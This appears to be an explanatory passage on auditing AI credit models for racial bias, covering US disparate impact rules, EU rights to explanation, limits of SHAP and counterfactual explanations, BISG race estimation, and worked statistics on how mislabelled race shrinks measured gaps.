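Disparate impact claims remain possible under other laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still covers many home loans and state laws recognizing disparate impact are unaffected, most notably New Jersey's. The rule change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Federal law also still allows such claims in employment, under the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*

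### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. She went to court for a proper explanation, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

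In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in a fully automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

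This goes further than the American rule. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary, says people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them. But a truthful counterfactual can fail to reveal that a model relies on a proxy for race. For example, "You would have been approved with a different postcode" explains the decision clearly but leaves out who lives in either postcode.

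An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose more, including a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The list could have helped with an audit, but it could have revealed an outcome gap only if it also included each person's race. The CJEU did not give her a right to see it. If a company objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

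The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that a person or organization makes using a high-risk system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it is most useful when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

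Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring and hiring. A chest X-ray classifier is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient would generally have no right to an explanation under this article. For a loan, "postcode and income" could truthfully describe the main elements and again not reveal that postcode is a proxy for race. BEUC, a European consumer organization, asks in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for EU guidelines that would make explanations meaningful and link them to enforcement and redress.

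An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether people must also wait to use Article 86, which depends on the high-risk category but is in the Act's chapter on post-market monitoring and market surveillance.

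### Proving discrimination and finding its cause

El-Sharif (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, summarizes an argument by Vale, El-Sharif and Ali that explanations cannot prove the absence of discrimination under EU law. The law distinguishes direct discrimination, through a criterion that refers to a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, through a criterion that only seems neutral. The argument runs roughly as follows:

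1. Both kinds require a comparison between a protected group and others, to see whether the protected group fared worse.
2. Post-hoc explanations describe how a model reached its outputs and are not designed to compare outcomes between groups.
3. They are also approximations. Some change from one run to the next, and some wrongly assume that inputs are independent.
4. A reassuring explanation is therefore compatible with discrimination and cannot rule it out.

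The second step matters more than the third. Interventional SHAP is exact and stable for the postcode rule, but it gives race zero attribution even though the refusal rates differ by 80 percentage points.

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali accept that explanations are useful when people design and develop models. A gap between groups does not by itself show what caused it. A lender facing a disparate impact claim may also need to know whether another model would serve the business as well with a smaller disparity. In the law school data described earlier, a counterfactual method pointed to the entrance test as a source of the gap, and removing the test score along with race cut the gap by more than half.

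That result does not always hold. In the evaluation of credit tools, dropping the suspect inputs hardly reduced the gap, while automated searches through many models found better alternatives. An explanation can suggest what to change, but the developer must still build the alternative and compare it with the original.

### The order of an audit

Explanations should come late in an audit, after the auditor knows whether there is a gap to explain:

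1. Obtain each person's race, or estimate it.
2. Measure the gaps in decisions and errors, with their uncertainty.
3. Run flip tests to look for direct dependence on race.
4. Check the explanation method on models whose bias is known.
5. Use the method to find the inputs responsible for any gap.
6. Change those inputs or retrain the model without them, and measure the gap again.

Self-reported race is the best starting point, but many lenders don't have it. American mortgage lenders have to collect it, whereas Regulation B generally forbids other lenders to ask, with exceptions such as testing their own compliance. They often estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

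P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a given area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for white people. The estimated chance that a person with that surname in that area is Black is therefore 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73%.

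Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm in its 2026 rule that they could keep using such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule neither prohibits nor endorses the practice.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a bank approves 80% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 1,000 Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. An auditor estimates each applicant's race and is wrong for a random 20% of each group.

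| Estimated race | Actually white | Actually Black | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 800 | 200 | 640 + 120 = 760 | 76% |
| Black | 200 | 800 | 160 + 480 = 640 | 64% |

The measured gap is only 12 points, because each estimated group is a mixture of the two real ones. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (c_W + c_B − 1)

where c_W is the share of people labelled white who are white, and c_B is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. Here the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

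The measured gap can shrink even more when one group is small. If there were 9,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and only 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, the people labelled Black would be 900 Black applicants and 900 white ones. The measured gap would then be 9.8 points, less than half the true gap.

The formula assumes that mistakes about race are unrelated to the decisions, given a person's real race. This assumption can fail when the auditor estimates race from addresses that the model also uses. In the postcode example, the bank refuses 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. An auditor who guessed race from postcode alone would put every refused applicant in group 1 and every approved applicant in group 0, and would measure a gap in refusal rates of 100 points when the real gap is 80. The estimates, and their relation to the decisions, are therefore worth checking on a sample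 of people who have reported their own race.

The auditor also needs to allow for chance. With approval rates of p₁ and p₂ among n₁ and n₂ people, an approximate 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For the measured gap of 12 points, this gives a range of 8 to 16 points. The true gap of 20 points is outside that range because the margin covers only chance variation in who applied, not errors in the labels. If the auditor knows the multiplier is 0.6, dividing by it gives a corrected gap of 20 points, with a wider range of 13 to 27. With only 100 people in each group, the uncorrected range would be about −1 to 25 points, so the auditor could not rule out a gap of zero.

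### From the gap to the inputs behind it

A model that passes the flip tests may still depend on proxies, and explanations become useful at this point.

Before relying on an explanation method, the auditor should test it on models trained on similar data, some to use a chosen proxy and others not to, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags. If the method flags the proxy in 18 of 20 models that use it and 6 of 20 that do not, a flag is three times as likely for a model that uses the proxy (0.9/0.3), so it triples the odds that the audited model uses it. If the method flagged 18 models in both groups, a flag would not change those odds. The test models should have the same kinds of inputs as the audited one, because a method that works on ten unrelated columns may fail on hundreds of correlated ones.

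One way to look for a proxy is to compare the explanations given to similar people. Popoola and Sheppard propose that an explanation E should have the same distribution in every group among people with the same task-relevant inputs:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

The result depends on which inputs the auditor considers relevant. If only income is relevant to a loan, the postcode rule fails, because among people with the same income, postcode gets large attributions more often for group 1 than for group 0. If postcode is relevant too, the auditor compares only people with the same postcode, and the rule passes. Before running the test, the auditor therefore has to decide whether postcode is a legitimate reason for a loan decision.

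Once the auditor suspects that an input causes the gap, the last step is to change that input and measure the gap again. The auditor also needs to check the labels, because no change to the inputs would have revealed that the health-care program was predicting costs when hospitals wanted to know about illness.

### What each level of access allows

Few auditors have everything these steps require. Access to a model comes in three main forms, which an owner may grant separately.

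| Access | What the auditor can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (submitting cases and seeing the outputs) | Flip tests, LIME, SHAP and other tests with altered inputs | The gap among real applicants |
| Data (past cases with decisions, race and outcomes) | Outcome gaps and checks on the labels | The model's response to altered inputs |
| Weights (the numbers inside the model) | All the tests that queries allow, plus gradients, Grad-CAM and probes | The gap among real applicants |

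The outsiders who studied COMPAS had data but could not query the model, so they could measure its error rates but could not determine whether it depended on race. An auditor who can only query a model can show that it penalizes a postcode, but not how many Black applicants this affects. Retraining a model requires its weights, the training data and a description of the training process.

Access to a model's weights is especially useful when auditing image classifiers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an auditor who estimates a gradient map through queries has to run the model one extra time for each number. An auditor with the weights can calculate the whole map in a single backward pass through the network.

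According to the survey by Popoola and Sheppard, a model's owner can also make a discriminating model's explanations look innocuous.

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the personal data and other information they need for their work. An authority could therefore obtain a company's past decisions and details of its model, while a person the company refused might receive only a short explanation. However, the company's records may not include race, and the authority would then have to estimate it first.
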